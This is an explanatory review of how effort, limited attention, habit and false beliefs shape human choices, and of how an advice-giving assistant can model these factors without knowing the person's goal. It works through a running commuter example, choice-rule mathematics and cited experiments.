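# Reward-independent factors in human decision making and how an assistant can adapt to them without knowing the goal

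## What is a reward-independent factor?

A reward-independent factor is anything that affects a person's choices and stays the same when the person's goal changes. Examples include the effort someone will put into planning, lapses of attention and memory, false beliefs, and habit. These factors matter especially to assistants, meaning systems that help a person who still makes the decisions, because an assistant often has to infer the goal from what the person does. If it attributes every choice to the goal, it can infer the wrong goal, and the person may then refuse its advice or carry it out badly.

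Suppose a commuter wants to get to work sooner but still drives the same road every morning, even though a faster one opened some months ago. Planning a new route may seem like more effort than the saved minutes are worth. She may not have noticed the new road, or she may wrongly believe that it is jammed at eight o'clock. Or she may turn left at the lights out of habit.

Transport researchers have found signs of all of these factors in real travellers, but have seldom separated one cleanly from the rest. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes drivers who change route only when the saving is large enough, since the effort of learning a new path can outweigh a small gain. *Incorporating the inertia effect into a route choice model* (Arriagada, Prato and Munizaga, 2025) used smart-card records from Santiago, Chile, to follow passengers before and after a new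 metro line opened. In the fitted model, habit was the main reason that passengers who had taken up the new line went back to their former routes. An example involving false beliefs comes from *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026), whose model assumes that each driver minimises perceived travel time. In that model, one driver perceived the chosen route as taking 17.7 minutes and the truly shortest one as taking 25.9. These figures are the model's reconstruction, not the driver's own answers, so what looks like a false belief could well be a habit.

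The clearest evidence that travellers miss better routes comes from a strike that closed part of the London Underground for three days in February 2014. *The benefits of forced experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) compared commuters who had to find another way to work with commuters who did not. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, Larcom, Rauch and Willems report that lasting changes of route were about five percentage points more common in the first group. Every old route was open again after the strike, so some of these commuters had evidently found a better one. The effect was larger in areas where the Tube map distorts distances more, which suggests that poor information was part of the cause.

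Asking the commuter for her reason may not help much. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes a study of coffee drinking in which habit and tiredness had effects of similar size, but participants attributed their drinking far more to tiredness. Paying them for accurate answers did not remove the error.

### The terms

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (where the commuter is, and at what time), actions (turn left, drive on), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action), and rewards. The reward function scores outcomes by how well they serve the person's goal. Its unknown parameters are written ω; for the commuter, ω might be the value of a saved minute relative to a litre of fuel. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value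 of an action is the expected total future reward from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards, so the Q-value of turning onto the new road covers the whole remaining drive.

A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q-value. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review written for engineers, say flatly that this assumption about people is false, and point to the violations that psychologists have documented since the 1970s. A common replacement is the choice rule

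P(a) = p(a) exp(β u(a)) / Σ_b p(b) exp(β u(b))

Here p(a) is the default probability of action a, meaning the probability that the person takes it without weighing the options. The utility u(a) is usually the Q-value, and the precision β sets how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the person follows the defaults, and as β grows, the person increasingly chooses the action with the highest utility. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) base their model of the person on this rule, which other researchers had derived from the idea that thinking takes effort.

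Their assistant gives advice and leaves the action to the person. It therefore needs a user model, a prediction of how the person will act, which they write as

π̂(a | s, a′; θ, ω)

This is the probability that the person takes action a in state s after receiving the advice a′. The hat marks it as the assistant's model, not the person's real policy. The parameters θ hold the reward-independent factors. Some can enter through p(a) and β. Others enter through the utility, because De Peuter and Kaski allow the person to compute Q-values on her own picture of the problem, which may leave out a road or make it look slower than it is. The acceptance probability, α, is the chance that the person follows a piece of advice.

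Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A goal-only assistant does this by assuming that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from random error. After watching the commuter pass the new road fifty times, it will conclude that she likes something about the old one. A factor-aware assistant also includes reward-independent factors, θ, in its user model, either given in advance or inferred, so it can consider that she may not have seen the turning.

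### Replacing the goal

A factor belongs in θ rather than ω if it stays the same when the person's goal changes. One can test this by replacing the reward function ω with a different one, ω′, keeping everything else about the person fixed, and checking whether the same value of θ still predicts what she does. Her behaviour will often change, since she now wants something else, but the value of θ must not.

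Suppose the commuter stops caring about time and wants to burn as little fuel as possible. A road that she never noticed is still missing from her options, and she still believes what she did about the eight o'clock jam. She would keep that belief even if traffic had no bearing on her new goal, such as avoiding tolls, although an assistant would then see no trace of it in her driving. A fondness for the view over the river, by contrast, is part of what she wants from the drive, so it disappears when her goal is replaced and belongs in ω. The road network also stays the same when her goal changes, but it is a fact about the task, not about her, and the MDP already includes it in its transition probabilities.

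Habit and effort are harder to classify. If her goal changes overnight, her habits stay the same, but a goal she pursues for a year will form new habits through repetition. The test therefore has to compare two goals at a single moment and ignore how the factor developed. Effort presumably varies with the goal, since she will compare more routes on the day of a job interview than on an ordinary Tuesday, so the number of routes she compares fails the test. The rate at which she trades planning against expected gain may pass, which makes it the better candidate for θ.

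One factor can push behaviour in opposite directions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulates travellers on a grid with rewarding and harmful squares, where a traveller may slip. An overconfident traveller takes the shortest path along the edge of the harmful region, and an underconfident one makes a long detour around it. Both misjudge the chance of slipping, and would still do so if the rewards moved to other squares. The paper also warns that real people may depart from the optimum in ways unlike any of its examples. A θ can hold only the factors that a designer thought to include or that a learning method can represent. A mismatch between the user model and how the person really decides is called misspecification.

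### Effort: part of the reward or beside it

Effort is the hard case, because two quite different accounts of it can fit the same choices. In one, planning is unpleasant and the commuter subtracts that unpleasantness from the value of the new road. In the other, the old road is simply her default, and the new one has to overcome it. Write Δu for the utility of the new road minus that of the old, and k for the strength of the default, the logarithm of p(old)/p(new). The choice rule then gives

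log-odds of taking the new road = β Δu − k = β (Δu − k/β)

The left-hand form keeps the default separate from the reward, while the right-hand form replaces the default with a penalty of k/β in the utility. Both forms give the same probabilities.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, convert a default into part of the reward in this way for an assistant that proposes changes to a design. The person's default is to reject a proposal, more strongly the further it lies from the current design, and this becomes a penalty for the effort of evaluating it, subtracted from the proposal's value. They keep the parameters for preference and evaluation separate, so a rejection can mean that the proposal was too hard to check as well as that it was unwanted. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, states more generally that, for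 sequences of decisions, any uneven default over actions can move into the reward function without loss of generality.

The rewriting holds for only one value of β. If the commuter takes more care one morning and β doubles, a default of strength k is worth half as much in units of utility, while a real cost is worth the same as before. An assistant that sees her only on ordinary mornings can't use this difference to tell the two apart. Identifiability is the question of whether even unlimited data could single out the true parameters.

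A reward function, as defined above, scores outcomes. The strain of a tiring drive is an outcome and belongs in ω, whereas the effort of working out the route is not an outcome and belongs in θ, even when a formula includes it as a cost. This division is a convention. The test for reward independence works only if the swap is confined to the part of the utility that scores outcomes. If the entire utility is replaced, including the planning cost, planning effort no longer looks reward-independent.

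The two accounts also call for different help, even where they predict the same behaviour. Economists see this problem in pension plans and health insurance, where people tend to stay with the option they already have. In *Rationalizations and Mistakes* (2018), Goldin and Reck use the term "as if" costs because people behave as if switching were a burden, whether or not it is. If the burden is real, forcing everyone to choose is harmful, and a default that suits many of them is better. Active choice is generally the better policy if people are simply making a mistake. Their *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022) finds that, within a broad class of models, nobody can determine the best policy without settling whether the burden is real. The commuter's assistant faces the same question. If planning really wears her out, it should plan for her or leave her alone. If she merely overestimates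 the trouble, a push to try the new road once could benefit her for years.

Outside evidence can sometimes help show whether a real cost explains a choice. Larcom and colleagues calculated how large the search cost would have to be to explain why London commuters had not found their better routes before the strike. If the commuters searched optimally, trying the most attractive untried route would have had to cost more than £380. The figure depends on a particular theory of search and on a money value for commuting time, but the calculation used conservative numbers. £380 for one trial journey is hard to believe, so real effort alone does not explain why they kept to their old routes. The result does not show whether habit, a false belief or something else explains the rest.

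### Two senses of not knowing the goal

An assistant can lack knowledge of the goal in two senses. In the more common one, it starts without knowing the goal and infers it while helping. De Peuter and Kaski study a difficult version of this case. The person faces a new problem, so the assistant has no earlier record to learn from, and she can neither specify her reward function nor report her own biases. The assistant has to infer ω and θ together during the task.

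In the stricter sense, the assistant never learns the goal, because there is too little evidence or because the goal may change before the assistant can identify it. Its help must then be worthwhile across the range of goals the person might have. Showing the commuter current travel times could qualify, because it corrects her false belief whatever she wants from the drive. Telling her to take the new road does not qualify, because it would be bad advice under some goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a case between the two senses. The person's preference may change every round, and the assistant sees each action but never the preference behind it, so it can learn how to respond to actions but not what the person wants in a given round.

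### Earlier frameworks

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents a hidden-goal MDP, in which a person picks a goal from a finite set and the assistant sees everything except that goal. The two take turns, and the assistant chooses its actions to maximise total reward from the person's perspective. The model takes the person's policy as given, and that policy "need not be optimal in any sense". It can therefore reflect habits and false beliefs, but only if the assistant already has a policy that includes them. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant will often lack an accurate policy for a new person and must first estimate one, which they do by initially assuming that people are close to rational. In tests with human subjects in two game-like environments, their assistants substantially reduced the work that people had to do.

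*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a player in a game rather than as part of the environment. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows its parameters (written θ in that paper, not ω). Since the human gains when the robot understands the reward, the best joint strategy can include teaching, where the human accepts a worse result now to show the robot what matters. The reward parameters are the only private information in the game, which keeps the mathematics manageable but means the model cannot represent a hidden habit or a road that the human has overlooked. The optimal solution requires more of people than ordinary rationality does, since they must choose their actions with the robot's learning in mind. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For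 Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. De Peuter and Kaski object that this line of work can accommodate biases only if the assistant knows them beforehand.

Recent formulations are broader in theory. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) defines assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's rewards, and treats user and assistant as two decision-makers who each see only part of the situation. The user's expertise, fatigue or memory then becomes a hidden state that the assistant may try to estimate. Nobody can compute the solution to the general problem, so designers simplify it, often by assuming the user's policy is known and solving only for the assistant's. Much current theory, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*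 (2026), still assumes that only the objective is hidden from the assistant. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), however, the robot is uncertain about the human's "type", which covers both the human's tastes and how far the human falls short of full rationality.

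## How do effort, attention and habit shape choices?

A default alone can make an assistant infer the opposite of what a person wants. Take the commuter again. Let the new road be better for her by one unit of utility, let β be 1, and let her default probability be 0.9 for the old road and 0.1 for the new one. The choice rule then gives

P(new) = 0.1 e¹ / (0.1 e¹ + 0.9 e⁰) = 0.272 / 1.172 ≈ 0.23

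She takes the better road on 23% of mornings. With equal defaults she would take it on 73%.

A goal-only assistant leaves out the 0.9 and assumes she has no default toward either road. It therefore takes the log-odds of choosing the new road, ln(0.23/0.77) ≈ −1.2, as the difference in utility, and concludes that the old road suits her better by about 1.2 units, when in fact the new road does. The error equals the strength of the default, ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. More data makes the assistant more confident in its estimate without reducing this error. The 95% margin narrows from roughly ±0.7 after 50 mornings to ±0.2 after 500.

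Effort, limited attention and habit can each bias her toward the old road in this way. They differ in how they respond to higher stakes or a new goal, so an assistant that has measured the 0.9 also needs some idea of its cause to predict what she will do next month.

### Effort

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", under which an animal gradually learns to choose the less laborious of two actions that bring the same reward. Psychologists and economists long assumed that the law covers mental work too. Kool, McGuire and colleagues knew of no direct test of this assumption, so they ran six experiments, reported in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

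In the first, 43 people each made 500 choices between two decks of cards. Each card they picked showed a blue or purple digit. They had to say whether a blue digit was less than five, or whether a purple digit was even. One deck repeated the previous trial's colour 90% of the time and the other only 10%, so people who picked the second deck usually had to switch tasks. Nobody told the participants about this difference, yet they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

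Participants had no reason to choose the easier deck to save time, because the experimenters had told them the session would last an hour whatever they did. Fear of mistakes does not explain the preference either, because the fourteen participants who made a higher proportion of errors on the easier deck still chose it on 80% of trials. Another twelve said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after the experimenters described it, and they still chose the easier one 71% of the time. People can evidently avoid mental work without being able to report it.

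The preference takes time to develop. In the second experiment, which used a different task, it was absent in the first five-minute run and strong by the third. It also appears in mental arithmetic. When 16 people could choose between subtractions with and without carrying a digit, they chose the ones without on 73% of trials. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar task-switching test with 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time.

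Under the choice rule, choosing the easier deck 68% of the time corresponds to a head start of about 0.75 for that deck, a third of the 2.2 for the commuter's old road. If effort alone explains her default, planning a route must take her much more effort than switching between digits.

Money can offset this reluctance. In another pair of experiments, participants won a game by either filling or emptying a board of 88 cells. Switching aims meant reversing which key to press for which colour. Occasionally the board jumped to a new position. When the jump left the other aim closer, unpaid participants kept to the slower aim 43% of the time, although they picked the slower aim only 34% of the time at the start of a game. When Kool and colleagues paid a different group for each finished game, the figures were 32% and 30%. A fixed tendency to keep the current aim would also matter less as the stakes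 rose, but on these group averages it would have lowered the 43% only to about 39%. Payment therefore seems to have made people more willing to do the mental work of switching, as expected if they weigh that effort against the reward. Oddly, ten cents a game worked no better than one cent.

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, put this weighing into a formula. Control here means the mental work of pursuing a goal against distraction or a strong competing response. A control signal specifies which task to pursue and how intensely, and its expected value is

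EVC(signal, state) = Σ_i P(outcome_i | signal, state) × Value(outcome_i) − Cost(signal)

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the brain picks the control signal with the highest expected value, given the possible outcomes and the mental effort required. The value of an outcome includes the immediate reward and the discounted value of the best control the person can exert afterwards. Stronger signals take more effort. In their account, a person therefore adds mental work until the effort of adding a little more would outweigh the benefit.

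Suppose the first alternative route the commuter looks up saves her four minutes on average, the second a further two, the third one, and the fourth half a minute. The effort of each search is equivalent to losing a minute and a half on an ordinary day, so she looks up two routes and stops. On a day when a minute is worth twice as much to her, the same savings are worth eight, four, two and one ordinary minutes, so she looks up three. The higher stakes change how many routes she looks up, but not the effort of each search, which is the candidate for θ.

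People sometimes make little effort because they expect it to make no difference, rather than because they find it too demanding. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) describes an experiment that used cardiovascular response to measure effort. Effort rose as a task went from easy to moderate to hard, and fell when the task was impossible. The formula predicts this drop, because no intensity of control is worthwhile if none improves the outcome. A commuter who has never looked for a better route may find the search tiring, or she may believe there isn't one.

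How much effort deters people can also depend on when they have to do the work. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* studied people who were offered real money for mental work. As in earlier studies, they valued a reward less when it took more effort. Delaying the work made the offer more attractive, but only at the highest level of effort. Someone might therefore agree on Friday to replan her route on Monday, then decide on Monday that it takes too much effort.

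### The resource-rational formula

The card decks measure which task people would rather do, not how much they think before choosing. Kool and colleagues expect the same reluctance to govern the choice of a decision strategy, and a broader theory, resource rationality, builds on that idea. It holds that people use their limited time and mental capacity as well as they can. Ho and Griffiths recommend it to engineers because, unlike a list of biases, it makes predictions for situations that nobody has tested. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, give the definition, which they credit to Lieder and Griffiths:

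RR(h, E, B) = 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ)]

Here h is a decision strategy, E the environment and B the person's brain. The first term is the expected utility of the strategy's result. The second is the expected cost of the thinking, which depends on the time t_h until the strategy stops and the mental resources ρ it uses. Of all the strategies the brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest RR, averaged over the situations the environment presents.

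To find it, Skirzyński and colleagues model thinking as its own decision problem, a metalevel MDP. Its states are the person's beliefs, and its actions are computations, such as looking up the travel time on one more road. Each computation has a cost. Another action ends the deliberation, and its reward is the value of the best plan according to the person's beliefs at that moment.

The utility of the result belongs to ω, and the costs and the set of feasible strategies belong to θ. The best strategy depends on both, so a person may use a mental shortcut under one goal but not under another. One such shortcut is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial guess. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lieder and colleagues in which people estimated when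 buses would arrive. The strength of anchoring varied with the cost of time and the cost of error, and incentives for accuracy could reduce it. An assistant would therefore be wrong to record "anchors strongly" as a permanent trait of such a person.

The theory has had some success in describing people, though its flexible cost term makes it easy to fit after the fact. In *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023) studied people managing a simulated farm. A strategy that looks only one step ahead had best explained the largest share of earlier participants in this task, so the researchers computed which intermediate target would most help someone who plans that way. The target raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.70 in simulation, and it also improved the performance of real online workers. This is a harder test than fitting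 old data, because a wrong account of people's limits would probably have produced a useless target.

An assistant can learn a model of a person from data alone, but it needs less data if it builds on such theories. Ho and Griffiths report that, given choices on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, an unconstrained neural network predicted people better than any existing psychological theory. A model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with far less data. The theories help most when data is scarce, as it is for an assistant that has watched only fifty mornings of driving.

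### Who avoids effort

People avoid effort to very different degrees. In three of Kool and colleagues' experiments, with 72 participants in all, individuals ranged from indifference to a strong preference for the easier option, and nobody showed a marked preference for the harder one. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* took differences in skill into account and found that when the two levels of demand were close, participants were on the whole indifferent, though some preferred the harder task.

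People's avoidance of mental effort is not simply related to their ability. Among 19 people whom Kool and colleagues tested, those who slowed down more when switching tasks tended to avoid switching more (a correlation of 0.54). In the sample of 811, however, people with higher IQs avoided mental demand slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). These results may both hold, since switching speed and IQ are different things, but an assistant could not safely guess how much a person minds effort from how capable she seems.

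Researchers also disagree about whether mental effort is unpleasant in itself. David and colleagues pooled 170 studies, with 4,670 participants, that used a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. More effort was associated with more negative feeling in almost every kind of task and population. In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) argue that it is premature to conclude from this that effort is inherently unpleasant. They say that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone thinks, and that the tasks may not have included thinking that people choose to do. This objection is strong for activities such as crosswords or chess, but weaker for replanning a morning commute, which few people do for pleasure.

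Kool and colleagues answer the crossword problem by saying that the effort still counts against doing the crossword, but the solver gets something that outweighs it. This answer could make the theory impossible to refute, since one can always suppose a hidden reward. They reply that the theory makes a firm prediction when the two options have equal rewards, as with the decks.

### Attention

Attention can be scarce even when thinking is easy. Rational inattention is the theory that people cannot process all the information available to them, and choose what to attend to with that limit in mind. The theory began in economics with *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), which let actions depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity, limiting how much information reaches the person at a time. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015)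 applied the idea to choices among a few separate actions and derived the choice rule. The result also explains where p(a) and β come from.

Each morning the roads are in some state x, for instance "new road clear" or "new road jammed". The commuter does not know x in advance, but she knows how often each state occurs, g(x). She can learn more before choosing by listening to the radio or looking down the slip road. The theory describes her by P(a|x), the probability that she takes action a when the state is x, without modelling how she gets her information. P(a|x) is enough because telling apart two pieces of news that lead to the same action would waste attention, so at the optimum each action corresponds to a single belief about the roads.

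The average frequency of an action, over all mornings, is

p(a) = Σ_x g(x) P(a|x)

The information that her choices use is the mutual information between the state and the action:

I = Σ_x g(x) Σ_a P(a|x) ln [P(a|x) / p(a)]

If she does the same thing whatever the state, every ratio is one, every logarithm is zero, and she uses no information. The more closely her actions follow the state, the larger I becomes. With λ as the price of a unit of information, she chooses the probabilities P(a|x) that maximise expected utility minus the cost of information:

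Σ_x g(x) Σ_a P(a|x) u(a,x) − λ I

subject to the probabilities summing to one in each state.

Now increase P(a|x) by a tiny amount. Expected utility rises at the rate g(x) u(a,x). The information used rises at the rate g(x) ln [P(a|x)/p(a)]. (The change also moves p(a), but the extra terms cancel.) At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every action that she ever takes in that state, or she could do better by shifting probability from one action to another. Dividing by g(x) gives

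u(a,x) − λ ln [P(a|x) / p(a)] = c(x)

where c(x) is the same for all actions. Solving for P(a|x) gives

P(a|x) = p(a) exp(u(a,x)/λ) × exp(−c(x)/λ)

The last factor does not depend on the action, so the requirement that the probabilities sum to one determines it:

P(a|x) = p(a) exp(u(a,x)/λ) / Σ_b p(b) exp(u(b,x)/λ)

This is the choice rule, with β = 1/λ. The default p(a) is how often she chooses the action on average, and β is high when information takes little effort to get. If the actions look alike before she investigates, the defaults are equal and the rule reduces to the ordinary logit model, which is in effect what the goal-only assistant used.

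The frequencies p(a) appear on both sides of the solution, so their values have to agree with the choices they produce. Suppose λ is 1 and the new road is better by one unit on 31.5% of mornings and worse by one unit on the rest. The solution is a default of 0.9 for the old road and 0.1 for the new one, the same numbers as before. The commuter takes the new road on 23% of the mornings when it is better and on 4% of the others. On this account, her default is a sensible policy for someone for whom checking takes effort, because the old road is usually better and she leaves it only when something catches her attention.

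### Whether the default survives a change of goal

If the default comes from rational inattention, it depends on the goal. In their review *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) point out that the bias towards an action acts like the same bonus to its utility in every state, but that the size of the bonus depends on the options and the person's prior beliefs and preferences. If the commuter's time were worth twice as much, so that the two roads differed by two units, the default probability of the new road would rise from 0.10 to 0.26, and she would take it on 72% of the mornings when it is better. If the difference fell below about 0.78 units, the default probability would be zero. She would never take the new road or check it, and an assistant would see her behave as if the road did not exist.

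On this theory, p(a) does not belong in θ, because replacing the goal would change it. ω, the commuter's expectations about the roads, and λ together determine p(a). Of these three, only λ might be a fixed trait.

Even λ qualifies only if each unit of information a person takes in reduces her utility by a fixed amount. Sims at first used a hard limit on the amount of information, as Maćkowiak and colleagues note, and the two versions have different implications when the stakes rise. With a fixed penalty per unit, higher stakes make it worthwhile to take in more information. If she instead has a fixed capacity and already uses all of it, doubling every utility doesn't change her choices, because the best use of the capacity is the same as before. An assistant that measured β in units of utility would find that it had halved, so the capacity would be the quantity to store in θ.

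The theory also predicts how people choose from lists of options, which matters for a system that presents them. If a navigation app shows the same road under two names and the commuter knows that they are the same road, she ignores the duplicate. The ordinary logit model would count the duplicate as a third option, so if two equally good roads each had a one-half share, listing one of them twice would raise its total share to two thirds. Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make someone more likely to choose an existing one, because the new option can give them a reason to find out more. No model that only adds random noise to fixed utilities can produce this effect.

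*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) reports laboratory experiments in which participants could earn more by looking more carefully. Participants adjusted their attention to the incentives, as the theory requires. But their choices did not fit a cost of attention proportional to mutual information, the assumption that produces the exponential form of the choice rule. A more general cost function fitted better. It allowed attention to respond more flexibly to incentives and made some states harder to tell apart than others. A commuter, for example, can see at a glance that a road is closed, but not that it is slow. The exponential rule is therefore a convenient approximation, and an assistant that relies on it has a somewhat misspecified model of human choice.

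### Habit

Rational inattention describes where someone's default should settle for a given goal, while habit concerns defaults that persist after the goal changes. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the name of one colour printed in another. Without instructions, they read the word. Naming the ink colour takes control, which Shenhav and colleagues treat as effortful, so some of the apparent effort of a new action can come from overriding an old one.

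Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, model habit as the result of repetition alone. Each action a in each state s has a habit strength H(s, a) between zero and one. After every choice, the strengths in that state change as follows:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [1 − H(s, a)] for the action taken

H(s, b) ← H(s, b) − η H(s, b) for every other action b

The learning rate η sets how quickly habits form, regardless of reward. If η = 0.05 and the commuter takes the same road every morning, the strength of that habit rises from 0 to 0.9 in 45 mornings, whether the drive is pleasant or not.

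Reward still matters, but indirectly. The model also contains a goal-directed controller, which learns what actions lead to and computes their Q-values. At first this controller does most of the choosing and tends to pick rewarding actions. The repetition that follows turns those actions into habits, which persist when the reward is gone. A third component, the arbiter, combines the two influences. If w is the weight on habit, and c_h and c_g scale the two influences, the log-odds of taking the new road are

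(1 − w) c_g [Q(new) − Q(old)] − w c_h [H(old) − H(new)]

This has the same form as βΔu − k, with habit supplying the default. As w rises, the old road's advantage grows and the effect of utility shrinks, which doesn't happen with a fixed default. The arbiter gives habit more weight when habits are strong, and less when outcomes depend closely on what the person does.

An older and more widely used account treats a habit as a stored value. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought, and sometimes uses this estimate to choose without considering what the action will lead to now. The estimate goes out of date when the goal changes, and only new experience corrects it.

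Both accounts predict that the commuter will keep to the old road for a while after she stops caring about time. They differ on actions that she repeats without liking them. For example, roadworks might force her onto an unpleasant detour for two months. If repetition alone builds habits, she will form a habit of taking the detour, but if habits depend on stored values, she will drop it once the old road reopens because its stored value is low. An assistant can treat a stored value as evidence of what she used to want (an earlier ω), whereas a habit that ignores value shows only what she used to do.

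On a third account, people repeat actions because doing so takes less memory. Gershman (2020) points out in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity* that a policy with a different response for every state takes more memory than one that responds to most states in the same way. Limiting this complexity leads to the same mathematics as rational inattention, and so to a choice rule in which each action's default probability is its average frequency across states.

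Changing the stakes helps to separate this account from pure repetition. When the commuter's time doubles in value, she takes the new road on 45% of the mornings when it is better if her default stays at 0.1, and on 72% if she has adjusted her default to the new stakes, as calculated above. The adjustment may take time, though, so an assistant that looks too early could mistake an economical policy for a fixed habit.

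### Tests of habit in animals and people

Researchers usually test for habit by outcome devaluation. They train an animal or a person to perform an action for a reward, make the reward worthless, and check whether the subject keeps performing the action. They give no reward during this check because the subject could otherwise learn afresh that the action is not worth taking. The procedure is similar to the test of replacing the goal.

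In a classic experiment, Adams (1982, *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*) trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with sickness. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less afterwards, while those that had earned 500 kept pressing much as before. Longer training had apparently turned a purposeful action into a habit.

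Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported the same pattern in people. Participants pressed buttons to earn two kinds of snack, some for one day and others for three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who trained for three days did not.

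This finding has been hard to replicate. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*, describe five experiments in which they tried to produce habits in people through long training. Two were attempts to replicate the snack result, and in others participants had to avoid something unpleasant or withhold a response whose reward had lost its value. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five. De Wit and colleagues conclude that when people differ on such tests, the difference more likely reflects the strength of their goal-directed control than the strength of their habits. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, repeated the snack experiment in four laboratories and again found no general effect of longer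 training, although exploratory analyses suggested that the effect depended on people's levels of stress and anxiety.

Habits may still form in such experiments but stay hidden because participants have time to override them. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, let them practise for days, and then changed some of the pairings. Participants pressed the new keys correctly when they had enough time. When they had to answer within a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old keys, and did so more often after longer practice. In *Measuring habit formation through goal-directed response switching*, Luque, Molinero and colleagues (2020) also found that after more practice, people took longer to switch away from a response that had lost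 its value.

These experiments lasted days, while the commuter has driven her road for years, so their failure to induce habits does not show that her habit is weak. But it is a reason to doubt that a habit has one fixed strength. If people can override a habit given a little time, then k depends on how long the commuter has to decide. An assistant that estimated k from choices she made at leisure would predict too few old-road turns on mornings when she reaches the lights in a hurry.

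## Why can the best action be bad advice?

Suppose the assistant knows exactly what the commuter wants, though in practice it often has to infer this. It can then work out the best action in every state. Recommending that action is right if she follows all of the advice, but if she follows only some of it, the advice can take her to a place that she handles badly on her own, and she may end up worse off than with no assistant.

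Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show this with a problem that has two decisions and three possible outcomes. In the commuter's terms, the old road gets her to work, with a reward of 0.5. The new road leads to an unfamiliar junction, where turning right is worth 1 and turning left, onto a motorway with no exit for miles, is worth −1. Without advice, she takes the old road. If she did reach the junction, she would turn at random.

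The assistant recommends the new road and then the right turn, and she accepts each piece of advice with probability α. At the junction she therefore turns right with probability α + (1 − α)/2 and left with probability (1 − α)/2. Her expected reward from that point is the difference between the two, which is α. She reaches the junction with probability α and otherwise stays on the old road, so overall she expects

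(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α = (1 − α)/2 + α²

At α = 0.25 this comes to 0.4375, less than she earns alone, and it exceeds 0.5 only when α is above 0.5.

Better advice takes into account that the junction is worth α to her, not 1. When α is below 0.5, the assistant should recommend the old road, and the right turn only if she reaches the junction anyway. She then earns 0.5, the same as she would without the assistant. The assistant can help more if she is less cautious. If she also chose between the two roads at random, she would earn 0.25 unassisted. With α at 0.25, recommending the new road and the right turn would raise that to 0.34, while recommending the old road and the right turn would raise it to 0.41.

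### Planning around the person's own policy

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give the general theory. They call the person's usual way of acting the baseline policy, π_base, and assume that what she actually does is a mixture of the advice and that baseline:

π_eff(a | s) = α π_adv(a | s) + (1 − α) π_base(a | s)

The formula leaves open why she deviates. For a fixed goal, α and π_base stand in for whatever effort, habit or false belief lies behind her choices. The same advice also gives the best guaranteed result if, instead of deviating at random, she resists it wherever that does the most damage, as long as she never gives it a weight below α.

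Finding the best advice is an ordinary MDP problem once the transitions and rewards have been changed. In the modified MDP, choosing action a means advising it:

P′(s′ | s, a) = α P(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) Σ_b π_base(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

r′(s, a) = α r(s, a) + (1 − α) Σ_b π_base(b | s) r(s, b)

Each piece of advice is in effect a lottery between the advised action and whatever the person would have done otherwise. The optimal policy for this modified problem is the optimal advice, and standard methods for solving MDPs will find it.

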